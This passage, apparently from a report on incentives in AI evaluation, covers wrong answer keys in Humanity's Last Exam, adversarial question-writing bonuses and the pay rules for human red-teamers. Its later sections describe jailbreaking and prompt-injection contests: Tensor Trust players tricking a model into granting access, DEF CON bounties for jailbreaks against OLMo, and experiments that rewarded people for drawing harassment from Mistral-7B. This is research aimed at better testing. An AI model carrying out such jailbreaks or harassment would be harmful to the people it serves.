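In *HLE-Verified*, a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba then reviewed all 2,500 questions (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They first asked outside experts to judge each question, its answer and the writer's explanation separately, and had several models attempt each question eight times. They kept 668 questions unchanged. For those that looked repairable, two independent groups of experts proposed corrections and a third settled on the final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

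The team kept only 27% of the questions unchanged, but not all of the rest had wrong answers. Many of the faults were in the explanations, which don't affect marking. Among the other mathematics questions, 37% of the answers were wrong, compared with 66% of the explanations. The figures for biology and medicine were almost the same (38% and 66%). A writer can reach the right answer by a bad argument, and a model that gives this answer still gets the mark. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the team mostly couldn't tell whether the answers were right.

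Some of the wrong answers were plain errors. One answer key placed the damage that causes an eye muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brainstem. Other corrections fixed notation, which accounted for 95% of the wording faults in computer science questions.

Correcting the questions raised every model's score. Zhai and colleagues report these results for the text-only questions, where "repaired" means that the team changed the wording or the answer:

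| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

These changes also show roughly how many questions had a fault that could affect a score. Apart from random variation, a model's score can change only on the repaired questions, so dividing the overall gain by the gain on those questions gives their share of the test. That share is 26% for GPT-5.2 (9.95 divided by 38.04) and for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a fault in the wording or the answer that the team was able to repair. If the same share holds for the questions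 with images, around two in five of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation.

The true share of faulty questions could be higher, since the uncertain group probably contains some. It could also be lower, because the team used models both to suggest corrections and to test the result. Experts made the final decisions, but if they favoured the models' answers, some of the "corrected" keys may be wrong and the improvement in scores may be overstated.

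The repairs also weaken one of the test's best-known findings, that models give wrong answers with great confidence. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model that gives a correct answer with high confidence is scored as overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Across the whole test, the repairs reduced the seven models' calibration error by an eighth to a fifth, so most of the overconfidence remains.

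### The pay, the filter or the review

FutureHouse's explanation combines payment for hard questions, a rule that models must fail to answer them, and reviewers who did not have to check the answers. No one ran the project with any of these removed, but the published numbers allow a rough test of the explanation.

About 19% of attempts (13,000 of 70,000) got past the models. If wrongly keyed questions got past them 95% of the time, the filter multiplied the share of wrong keys by about five. Writers would then have needed to make mistakes on only 3% of their questions to produce the 15.4% error rate the organisers found, or on 6% to produce FutureHouse's 29%. MMLU, which used no such filter, has errors in an estimated 6.5% of its questions. If HLE's writers had made mistakes at that rate, a third of the questions reaching the reviewers would have been faulty, which is more than either audit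 found. The calculation is crude, because the 70,000 attempts include repeated tries at the same question and the reviewers chose only some of the 13,000. But it shows that the filter could have produced error rates this high even with honest writers and no prizes.

The repaired questions provide better evidence. If a question got into the test because its key was wrong, rather than because it was difficult, models should find it comparatively easy once the key is corrected. All seven models did score higher on the repaired questions than on the corrected test as a whole, by less than a point for Gemini 3 Pro and by 14 points for Grok 4.1. However, using models in the repairs would also raise scores on those questions, so the result supports the filter explanation but doesn't prove it.

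The prizes' effect on the share of wrong keys is harder to estimate. The organisers awarded them by ranking the questions, each of which carried its writer's name, whereas *QuALITY*'s bonus rewarded writers for each failure. The prize money averaged $38 for each of the 13,000 questions that defeated the models. Co-authorship may have mattered more to academics, and it required only that a question be accepted. Either reward could have led writers to hurry or to submit questions outside their field. With a filter that multiplies errors by five, a reward that made writers wrong on one more question in a hundred would add about five percentage points to the share of wrong keys.

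A first step would be to compare the error rate of the 550 prizewinning questions with that of the other accepted questions, a comparison that neither the organisers nor Zhai and colleagues report. It would favour the prizewinners, because they presumably received more attention before they won. After the release, the organisers also accepted thousands of late submissions, many of which went into a second private set. An audit of these late questions would be more informative if their writers had no prospect of a prize.

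The review was the only stage that could have removed the wrong keys, though it did not create them. In the invented example at the start of this section, a review that catches half of the wrong keys and passes every sound question lowers the share of wrong keys from 29% to 17%. Two independent experts who are right 65% of the time would lower it to about 1% on four-option questions. They would also reject more than half of the sound questions, but a project with 13,000 candidate questions would still have enough left.

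HLE's prize pool could have paid for thorough checking. Spending 90 minutes on each of its 2,500 questions, the time GPQA spent per question, would have taken 3,750 hours, which the pool would have covered at $133 an hour. Jin and colleagues trace weak review to the way projects pay reviewers, but under HLE's instructions, reviewers did not have to do this checking.

On this evidence, the filter caused most of the wrong answer keys, and the thin review failed to catch them before the test was finished. The prizes may have made the problem worse, but nobody has shown that they did. A project that dropped the prizes but kept the filter and the thin review would probably still have a serious problem with wrong keys.

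Organisers can keep the filter if they follow it with a strong check. *Hard or Mislabeled?* built a set of difficult images from those that at least three quarters of 66 models got wrong, keeping only the ones whose labels two separate relabelling projects had confirmed. It scored only models that had played no part in the selection. HLE's organisers, by contrast, also reported scores for models they had used as filters. They acknowledge that these scores are low partly by design and that small movements near zero don't indicate progress.

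### Using a test with known errors

A defender of HLE can reply that a higher score still means a better model, even with some wrong answer keys, as long as models score well below the maximum those keys allow. If a share *E* of the keys is wrong and a model never matches a wrong key by accident, a model that answers a share *a* of the questions with correct keys will score (1 − *E*)·*a*. With 18% wrong keys, a model that can answer half of the correctly keyed questions scores 41%, and one that can answer all of them scores 82%.

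The corrected scores support this. The seven models rank in the same order before and after the repairs, so anyone who used the original test only to find the strongest of them got the same answer. In early 2026, models also still had some room to score higher, since Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think had failed to reach 50%.

The reply is weaker for other uses. The repairs cut Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 from 5.6 points to 3.5, so the original test exaggerated the difference between them. Claims about how far models fall short of experts depend on the score itself, which was more than 11 points too low for DeepSeek-V3.2. Stronger models also score closer to the limit set by the errors. The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to when models reach that limit.

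Close to that limit, a model can gain by sharing the writers' mistakes. FutureHouse describes a question about how long a pharmacist may keep using a single-dose glass ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the one-hour rule covers vials and that an ampoule must be used at once. They suspect that a slide in an online presentation misled the writer, and AI research tools often take the same wrong answer from that slide. On this question, such a tool scores higher than a model that reads the regulation correctly.

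Known errors can also carry over into later tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong keys from older benchmarks in newer ones, sometimes copied into many variants, because the newer benchmarks' builders had treated the original answers as settled. The researchers point out that developers may still be able to train on comparisons with no clear best answer, since the noise averages out over many examples. In a test, however, each of those labels counts as correct when models are ranked.

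## What bonuses for fooling a model do to questions and training data

A filter only decides which finished questions a project keeps. Many projects also show the writer the model's answer and pay extra when it is wrong. The writer sees the answer almost at once and revises the question until the model fails or the writer runs out of tries. Writers soon learn what the model is bad at, and the bonus encourages them to write more questions of that kind.

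### The rule in Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for later projects. NLI stands for natural language inference, a task in which the model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers gave Mechanical Turk workers a passage and one of these three labels, and asked for a statement that fitted the label but would fool the model. Workers had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model chose a different label, two other people checked the statement, and a third settled disagreements. The worker earned the bonus only if the checkers confirmed the worker's label.

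In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of statements, but this share fell to 18.3% when counting only statements where checkers confirmed the writer's label. In the second round, it fell from 16.6% to 8.1%, so about half of the apparent successes failed the check.

After each round, the researchers trained new models on the statements they had collected. Writers then needed 6.4 tries on average instead of 3.4, and the time per confirmed success rose from 199 to 355 seconds. The project raised writers' pay to match. From the second round on, it also picked each writer's opponent at random from several trained models, so writers couldn't rely on the quirks of one.

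In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into a public platform. They put the cost of an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with 50 to 64 cents for two older inference datasets, and called the extra expense a "research bet" that such examples would be worth more. They had no doubt that fooling a model was useful for testing it, but were less sure that the resulting data was generally good for training.

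### A randomised study of fooling bonuses

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomised experiment to test how trying to fool a model affects training data. Each of 741 workers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions and highlighted the answers in the text. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, a second tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and a third wrote without a model. Everyone earned a base pay of 75 cents. Workers in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question their model got wrong, so they could double their pay.

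Writers could earn this bonus without anyone checking the question. Other workers reviewed about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20% of that writer's reviewed questions were faulty. A writer who stayed below that limit could still profit from a few bad questions.

The project collected more than 150,000 questions over seven months for about $50,000. The researchers built three training sets of equal size from questions on the passages where at least one question had fooled the model. One contained the questions that fooled the model. Another contained random questions from the same group, whether or not they had fooled it. The third contained questions from the group that wrote without a model.

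The table shows how often RoBERTa, a model that neither group was trying to fool, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions from each set. Of the five tests, only the first two use questions written to fool a model, and other projects collected those questions.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the BERT group | Trained on questions written without a model |
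|---|---|---|---|
| Questions aimed at RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on questions written to fool a model improved results on other questions of that kind but mostly worsened them elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 unrelated tests when trained on ordinary questions instead, by more than ten points on six of them. Adding 23,100 existing questions to each training set narrowed the gap.

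Questions drawn at random from the BERT group usually made better training data than the ones that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues infer that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Wrong answer keys may also contribute to the difference, since they are more common among the questions a model misses. Counting the errors in each set would show how much they contribute.

The bonus also seems to have changed what people asked about. Among the validation questions, 13% of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 4% of those that fooled BERT. The researchers suggest that writers noticed BERT was good at dates. Some writers also ignored the instructions and asked about the passage itself, such as the order of the numbers in it.

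The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of seeing the model's answers, because the third group had neither. A fourth group that saw the answers but earned no bonus would have made it possible to separate them.

### Twenty rounds against a changing model

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. They collected 20 rounds of statements for the inference task, all about only ten passages, with 550 statements per round from each of three groups. One group wrote without a model, a second faced the same model throughout, and a third faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. As in Adversarial NLI, a writer earned the bonus only if the statement fooled the model and other people confirmed the label.

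The researchers then trained a model on each group's statements and tested it on about 980 new ones, mostly by experts who wrote without a model. After four rounds, the ordinary statements still gave the best results. After 20, the model trained on statements aimed at the changing opponent was the most accurate, at 84.4%, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. People scored 93.2%. The advantage was smaller when they trained a different kind of model on the same data (85.8% against 83.1%).

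The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, ordinary data was better for training when writers had spent only one or a few rounds trying to fool a model. Kaushik and colleagues also had at most five questions per passage in each set, while Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700 statements per passage. With that much data, even statements aimed at the unchanging model were better for training than ordinary ones.

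Retraining the model also makes writers find new tricks to earn the bonus, because the model learns the old ones. Against a fixed model, a writer can keep using the same trick, and the share of statements that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly constant. Statements written against the retrained model were longer and more varied, and their wording alone gave away the right label less often.

The later study doesn't overturn the earlier one's main finding, because its test statements were about the same ten passages as its training data, whereas Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on material from many other sources. Wallace and colleagues showed that many rounds can cover a small area thoroughly. It is still unknown whether the same method improves performance on unrelated material. A project that can run only one round has little reason to train on fooling questions alone.

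Checking the labels may also affect training. For *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, Li and Michael (2022) trained one model only on Adversarial NLI and another on ordinary inference data, then tested both on statements that 100 people had labelled. The models were about equally accurate, but the one trained on Adversarial NLI was much more confident on statements people disagreed about. Li and Michael suspect that requiring agreement on labels removes disputed examples, leaving few statements without a settled answer in the training data. Training on both kinds of data removed the problem, though there was nearly six times as much ordinary data.

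### Why a test built to beat one model is unfair to its relatives

If writers keep revising each question until a particular model fails it, that model will score zero on the resulting test, however good it is. An equally able model may do much better, because it makes different mistakes.

Adversarial NLI shows how far this can distort a comparison. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same two ordinary datasets, and on an ordinary test RoBERTa scored 90.8% and BERT 86.7%. On the first round's questions, which writers had designed to fool BERT, BERT scored 0% and RoBERTa 47.6%. In the second round, the writers tried to fool versions of RoBERTa, and BERT scored higher, 28.9% to 25.4%. Someone who saw only the second round would have picked the weaker model, although both scored below the 33% expected from guessing.

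Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used an automatic filter that removes the questions a chosen model finds easy, and applied it to four datasets with 18 models. When the filter and the model under test shared a base model, the tested model almost always fell in the rankings, usually by several places, and never rose. The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

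The ranking of two models changed with the choice of filtering model, even when neither had served as the filter. Some of this is noise. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after a strong model filtered the questions, and small differences then decided the order. The evidence on questions written by people is more limited, because the writers had tried to fool only two of the models tested.

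A developer who pays people to defeat its own model gets a useful list of that model's faults but a poor way to compare it with competitors. Using several unrelated models as opponents spreads the disadvantage of being targeted among them, as Humanity's Last Exam did to some extent. Phang and colleagues advise against using the opponent's score to measure how hard a test is.

### Paying for the gap between people and models

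A project can also pay writers for questions that people answer well and models answer badly. *WinoGAViL* (Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues, 2022) did this with an online game. A player sees five to 12 pictures, chooses a few and writes a one-word clue. For example, "werewolf" could point to a puppy and a full moon. A model and three other players then try to pick the same pictures.

The score is the number of pictures that both the guesser and the writer chose, divided by the number that either chose. If the three players averaged at least 80%, the writer earned a bonus that depended on the model's score:

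| Model's score | Writer's bonus per clue |
|---|---|
| Above 50% | none |
| Above 40%, up to 50% | $0.03 |
| Above 33%, up to 40% | $0.07 |
| Above 20%, up to 33% | $0.18 |
| 20% or less | $0.27 |

The project paid people to defeat the model, but its dataset included every clue that met the 80% standard, even those the model had solved. About 60% of the nearly 6,000 clues met that standard. Including them all avoids much of the unfairness that Phang and colleagues found, although the bonus still steers writers towards one model's weaknesses.

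One player admitted to sometimes giving up on a good clue and writing a "performance" clue instead, using words such as "human", "male" or "eyes" that the player knew people would find easy and the model would get wrong. These clues earned the bonus, but the player did not think they were creative or interesting. If people do better than models on a clue, the clue is solvable, but writers can produce that gap again and again by exploiting the same quirk.

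Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, put the gap into a formula called AdvScore. They start with a standard model from educational testing, which gives the chance that a person or an AI model with skill *β* answers a question correctly:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*β* − *θ*)))

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty, and *γ* measures how strongly success depends on skill. The researchers estimate these values from many people's and models' answers, then score each question:

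AdvScore = *μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*)

- *μ* is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's, where "skilled" means above average for the group.
- *δ* measures how much that chance varies among the most skilled people.
- *κ* rewards questions that separate strong from weak answerers, and simplifies to 1 − e^(−*γ*).

If skilled people have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and skilled models have a 40% chance, with *δ* at 0.1 and *κ* at 0.6, the score is 0.4 / 1.1 × 1.6, or about 0.58. If people also have a 40% chance, the score is zero, even though the models will probably answer wrongly.

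The researchers include *δ* to penalise ambiguous questions, but it never exceeds 0.5, so it lowers a score by at most a third. When a question is so ambiguous that skill makes no difference, the formula gives everyone the same chance and *δ* is zero, so the question scores badly only because *μ* is also zero.

Shared misconceptions are a more serious problem for AdvScore, as they are for expert checks. If the writer and most skilled people believe the same wrong answer and the models give the right one, the question gets a high score. This becomes more likely as models become more knowledgeable than the people who check them.

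The trivia experts in the project's contests competed for $1,100 in gift cards, which went to the three highest-scoring groups. Writers submitted 399 questions, of which 182 remained after editing and experts' objections. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) describes what appears to be the same collection with a different prize formula. This formula used the absolute difference between a question's difficulty for people and for machines, so a question that was easy for machines and hard for people could score as highly as the reverse.

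Their results show why it matters to compare models with humans. No human team or machine correctly answered 73 of the 184 edited questions, and a bonus for fooling models alone would have paid for all 73. When the models were hard to beat, writers sometimes resorted to vague or subjective questions. Only 57% of the trivia experts' questions and 38% of the college students' were acceptable.

### What recent projects pay for

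In 2021, *Dynabench* assumed that people could confirm the right answers to questions that models got wrong, and suggested that questions written to fool models might stay useful for longer, which would justify their cost. Some didn't last. By AdvScore's measure, skilled models had overtaken skilled people on the claims from *Fool Me Twice* by 2022. Recent projects therefore pay specialists for questions that few people can answer.

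*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paid mathematicians between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted question, from a pool of $260,000. The amount depended on which models failed. Questions that defeated only small or medium-sized models went into an easier set, and those that defeated all the large open models went into the "Challenge" set. The five highest earners, mostly professors, received a total of $68,000. The five most prolific contributors, all students, submitted 434 questions, mostly for the lowest tier.

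These prices changed what contributors wrote, much as BERT's skill with dates had done. Original contest-style problems took a long time to write and models often solved them, so contributors found it safer to build questions from obscure research papers. Son and colleagues acknowledge an "incentive misalignment". As models got better at searching, contributors often had to combine several papers to fool them.

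Contributors to *Soohak* had to supply a complete solution with each question but were paid only for accepted questions. Of the 101 people who submitted questions through the main system, 15 had none accepted, though the project had banned some contributors for submitting AI-written questions. A Challenge problem often took a day or more. A mathematician who values a day at $500 and gets one problem in three past the models needs $1,500 per accepted problem to cover the time. The price also has to rise as models improve. At a fixed price per success, the linguist who helped train OpenAI's models would earn about half as much against GPT-5 as against o3.

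Leaving the worked solution until last can reduce this unpaid work. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors first enter a question and its answer, and five models try it. Contributors write a worked solution only if at most three models succeed, so they spend less time on questions that prove too easy. When some models do succeed, their answers are also evidence that the answer key is right, although the project found that some answers were easy to guess.

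*Soohak* had less of this evidence for its hardest questions. Reviewers compared the models' solutions with the contributors' and corrected 87 items. An outside organisation later flagged about 5% of a random sample from the whole collection, most of which was easier material. If all the faults were in the Challenge set, they would affect about 15% of it. For 124 of that set's 340 questions, no model's answer supports the key, because none of the 11 models tested solved them.

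Son and colleagues also kept 99 rejected questions with contradictions, missing assumptions or no unique answer, and tested whether models would notice the flaws. No model noticed them more than half the time on average. A contributor can therefore expect most models to fail an unanswerable question. A project could guard against this by paying only when some models fail and at least one reaches the recorded answer by sound reasoning, but this would exclude questions that no model can yet solve.

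## How rewards steer red-teamers

A project that pays red-teamers for each harmful reply may pay for the same weakness many times, because a single weakness in a model can produce any number of such replies. Red-teamers also gain if whoever judges the replies is lenient. But they can't earn a bonus by recording a wrong answer, because they don't record an answer key.

### Four ways to pay for a harmful reply

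Suppose a red-teamer already knows one way to make a model misbehave. Producing another example of the same weakness takes five minutes, while finding a different one takes four hours. If the project pays $10 per harmful reply, four hours of repetition earns $480 and four hours of searching earns $10. To make the search worthwhile, the project would have to pay at least $480 for a new weakness, and someone would have to judge whether each reported weakness is new.

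Awarding a prize only to the first person who finds a weakness removes the reward for repeating it, but gives contributors reason to rush to submit findings before testing them properly, and to keep their methods secret. If the organisers define a weakness narrowly, a contributor can also reword an old finding and claim another prize.

Ranking contributors by their number of successful attacks gives a repeated attack as much credit as a new one. It also gives the leaders a reason to hide a productive method until their rivals have no time to copy it. Competition can still be useful. *Incentivizing Creativity* (2016) reports a large laboratory experiment in which tournaments substantially increased creative output. But ranking by number alone directs the extra effort towards whichever attacks are quickest to produce.

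Under novelty pay, a contributor earns more for a reply that differs from everything submitted so far. This sets contributors against each other, because every submission lowers the pay for similar ones that come later. Pay also depends on how the project measures difference. If a program compares subject matter, a contributor can apply a known weakness to a new subject and earn nearly as much as for finding a new one.

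All four rules need a test of success, and the cheapest is a program that scores each reply. Contributors who see the score can learn what raises it. A program that reacts to offensive words, for instance, might give a high score to a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The contributor would earn the bonus even though the model had done nothing wrong.

### What players repeated in Tensor Trust

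*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game of the same name that paid players for each success and ranked them by their winnings. Each player owned a pretend bank account guarded by a language model, and wrote the instructions that told the model when to grant access. Other players sent the model messages to try to get in. A successful attacker took 10% of the account's balance, or 5% if the defence lacked a closing instruction. If the attack failed, the defender earned a small sum.

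Soon after the release, the researchers noticed that the leading players were reusing attacks on lower-ranked accounts with weak defences. The researchers then sorted accounts into three ranks by balance and made anyone who attacked a lower rank obey a restriction, such as writing without vowels. This made easy targets less profitable, although a developer may learn little about what real attackers would do from attacks written to satisfy an arbitrary restriction.

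Repetition remained common. The first dataset contained 126,808 attacks, about 45% of them duplicates, leaving 69,906 distinct attacks. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed a later release with 563,349 attack records, including players' tests on their own accounts. They found 271,378 distinct texts, which fell into 121,226 groups once they put edited copies together, an average of more than four records per group.

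The game also showed players the full text of every attack on their account so that they could repair their defences, but many used the attacks themselves. When an attack beat a player, that player tried it on somebody else within a week 10% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached the player. Attackers had earlier received the text used in nearly a quarter of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly.

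Players copied attacks that the game scored as successes and rarely reused failures, even those that closely resembled successes. An attack counted only if the model's whole reply was "access granted". Sometimes the model began with those words and kept writing. The game scored these replies as failures, although an independent reader judged that 98% of a sample granted access at least partly. Players reused only 1.0% of the attacks that produced them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary failures. Chen and colleagues also compared cases where the same text had succeeded against one player and failed against another, and players still reused the successes much more often. The players were competing for pretend money, but the result suggests that contributors will collect whatever the scorer accepts, so its errors will carry over into the data.

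Defenders also responded to the scoring. They needed to stop attacks on one model, and many wrote nearly identical defences or relied on that model's quirks. When Toyer and colleagues built a test for other models, they could use only 3,839 of more than 39,000 distinct defences. For one part of the test, they also dropped every attack that players had tried on only one account, because it might not work elsewhere. Repetition therefore had some value, since an attack that had worked against several defences was more likely to reveal a general weakness. A project could pay for that evidence once rather than for every repeat.

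### How DEF CON changed its bounties

In 2024, AI Village, a group that runs events at the DEF CON hacking conference, tried to pay contributors for finding general weaknesses in a model. AI Village wrote in its announcement that its contest the year before had asked for single examples of bad behaviour. The new contest, Generative Red Team 2, targeted OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Contributors had to show that OLMo violated its model card, the document that states what a model is for and how it should behave. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, they had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

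Many contributors sent single prompts anyway. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a person can find a failure in about 100 guesses. Such a failure doesn't show where the model is systematically unsafe.

After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for a report that showed where the model card needed changing. They added a $50 bounty for a single valid prompt, rejudged all the earlier reports, and paid for more than 20 of them. Most of these were jailbreaks, which are requests that get round a model's safeguards. The organisers then stopped paying the $50 bounty for jailbreaks, although a jailbreak could still earn $500 if it revealed something the model card should include.

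*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024), which members of the judging panel co-wrote, says the $50 bounty "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that people could mass-produce. If one try in 100 succeeded and each took ten seconds, a contributor would find a $50 prompt about every 17 minutes. A $500 report would then pay better only if it took less than about three hours.

Many of the reports also had the same cause. While judging, the panel discovered that the event's safety filter was set more permissively than expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Correcting that one setting might have prevented many of the failures, but a bounty for every prompt would have paid for each of them separately.

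McGregor and colleagues nevertheless defend the small $50 bounty. One security engineer first submitted single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel refused them. After more discussion, he produced reports that won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 the event paid out, and the remaining $350 of his earnings equals seven small bounties. The panel believes he would have given up without the small bounties, or if it hadn't later raised the standard for jailbreaks. This is only one person's experience, but it supports paying newcomers a little for weak evidence and limiting how often they can collect those payments.

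### Who decided which reports were valid

The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner in the safety programme, UL Research Institutes. They assessed whether each reported flaw was important, whether the data supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. To handle 200 reports from 495 participants in two days, they began with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. They sent most reports back after the quick checks, usually because the contributor had given one example of a known kind of failure.

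Contributors could argue with the judges in person and resubmit. Volunteers called ombudspeople took the contributors' side in these discussions and helped them improve their reports. One participant, Farley, asked the judges what a model card was and whether a report needed statistics. He then resubmitted with nine more prompts, the percentage of incorrect responses, and the part of the model card he was disputing.

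The event's software logged every prompt and reply, so contributors couldn't show the judges only the failures. The logs also helped expose unsupported claims. Spot checks showed that the argument in several reports did not match the data, and the panel says it would ban contributors who submitted such reports from a commercial programme.

Other disputes had no such record to settle them. Whether a reply was harmful could depend on why the user wanted the information, or on the law and customs of a particular country. The panel consulted specialists but still had to make a judgement, and some of its members worked for the organisation whose model was under test. A company that judges complaints about its own product can save money and embarrassment by rejecting valid ones. The published account comes from the judges, so it can't show how often contributors thought they had lost unfairly.

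### Contest rules that reward waiting or extra accounts

In some contests, a jury chooses the winners. In OpenAI's challenge to find faults in its gpt-oss-20b model, entrants had to report previously unknown flaws, and a panel of industry experts picked the winners, according to *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by ndurner, an entrant who received an honourable mention. A jury can recognise a trivial variant that a counting rule would reward. However, entrants can't know in advance what the jury will value, and experts have to spend time reading each entry.

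Contests with fixed schedules are easier to predict and therefore to exploit. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) studies challenges in which entrants compete to improve a public record and can enter under several identities. In one of its examples, a $20,000 challenge from 2026 called QSB, the first prize was $1,000 in the opening week and $6,000 in the following two weeks. The organisers reset the baseline between the two periods so that early gains would not make the later period "unwinnable". A red-teaming project could adopt the same schedule, although QSB isn't a red-teaming contest.

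The reset helps latecomers, but it also gives early finders a reason to wait. An entrant with an improvement that is certain to win the first week's prize does better on average by holding it back if it has more than a one-in-six chance of winning the later prize.

QSB also set aside $6,000 to be split equally among everyone who improved the record by at least 3%. If ten people qualify, each gets $600. If one of them could qualify through five accounts, that person would collect five of 14 shares, or about $2,140. *Who Moved the Frontier?* describes the challenge's rewards but doesn't establish that entrants could split their work this way. Splitting may be easier in red teaming, because one weakness can yield many reports that look separate. The ARC Prize, another public contest, allowed each participant only one account in 2024, but such a rule only works if the organiser can enforce it.

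A project can also penalize weak submissions. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes the scoring in AIxCC, a contest for automated systems that find and repair software faults. Teams earned points for unique finds and correct repairs, among other things, and an accuracy multiplier then scaled their total for each challenge. If false submissions cut the multiplier from 1 to 0.9, a team with 100 points loses ten, while a team with ten points loses one. A similar penalty at DEF CON would have discouraged mass-produced reports, but it might also have driven away the security engineer, whose first submissions failed. Judges' mistakes would also hurt contributors more, and judges of harmful replies have no equivalent of running a program to see whether a repair works.

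### Two experiments on novelty pay

Automated red teaming already uses novelty rewards. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) rewarded a model for writing test cases unlike its earlier ones. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) tested whether a similar reward could stop people from duplicating one another's work. That paper is an unfinished draft with missing tables. A fuller version by the same three researchers, which corrects some of the draft's conclusions, is a chapter of Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026).

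The researchers recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Each person had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with loose safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing replies. An OpenAI moderation program immediately scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1.

The researchers also scored how much each reply differed in meaning from the most similar earlier reply obtained by anyone in the same pay group. They excluded replies from the current chat, so contributors could refine an idea without lowering their own score. Scores tended to fall as the collection grew, so the same reply could earn less if obtained later. The comparison included harmless replies, so one contributor's failed attempt could reduce what another earned for a harmful reply on the same subject.

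One group in each experiment saw only the harassment score, and the other saw both scores. For each chat, the best reply determined the bonus:

harassment pay = base + bonus × harassment

novelty pay = base + bonus × harassment × novelty

In the first experiment, novelty was also scored from 0 to 1. A reply with a harassment score of 0.5 and a novelty score of 0.4 earned half the bonus under harassment pay but only a fifth under novelty pay. If the novelty group did worse, lower pay might have been the reason. The researchers therefore scored novelty from 1 to 2 in the second experiment. The same reply earned 70% of the bonus under novelty pay, and novelty pay could never be lower than harassment pay.

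This change also weakened the incentive to write novel replies. Raising a reply's novelty from 0.3 to 0.5 increased its bonus by 67% in the first experiment. In the second, the corresponding rise from 1.3 to 1.5 increased it by only 15%. Someone who ignored novelty could still earn as much as a person on harassment pay.

The table shows the average scores for the reply with the highest combined score in each chat. Novelty is on the 0-to-1 scale throughout, and the combined score is harassment multiplied by novelty.

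| | First experiment, harassment pay | First experiment, novelty pay | Second experiment, harassment pay | Second experiment, novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Novelty pay reduced harassment by 28% in the first experiment and 22% in the second, without significantly increasing novelty. The combined score also fell, but the evidence for that is weaker. If novelty pay made no difference, combined scores would differ this much by chance about 5% of the time in the first experiment and 7% in the second.

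Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the result. In the first experiment, people on novelty pay sent slightly fewer messages per chat (8.5 against 9.3), but in the second, where they could earn more, the two groups sent almost the same number. Walter attributes the lower scores to the difficulty of pursuing two goals at once. As evidence, the dissertation reports that people on novelty pay mostly got less harassing replies even when they used the same general approach as the other group. But people on novelty pay may also have moved to subjects where the model was harder to provoke. The experiments can't separate the effect of paying for novelty from that of showing a second score, because no group saw the novelty score without being paid for it.

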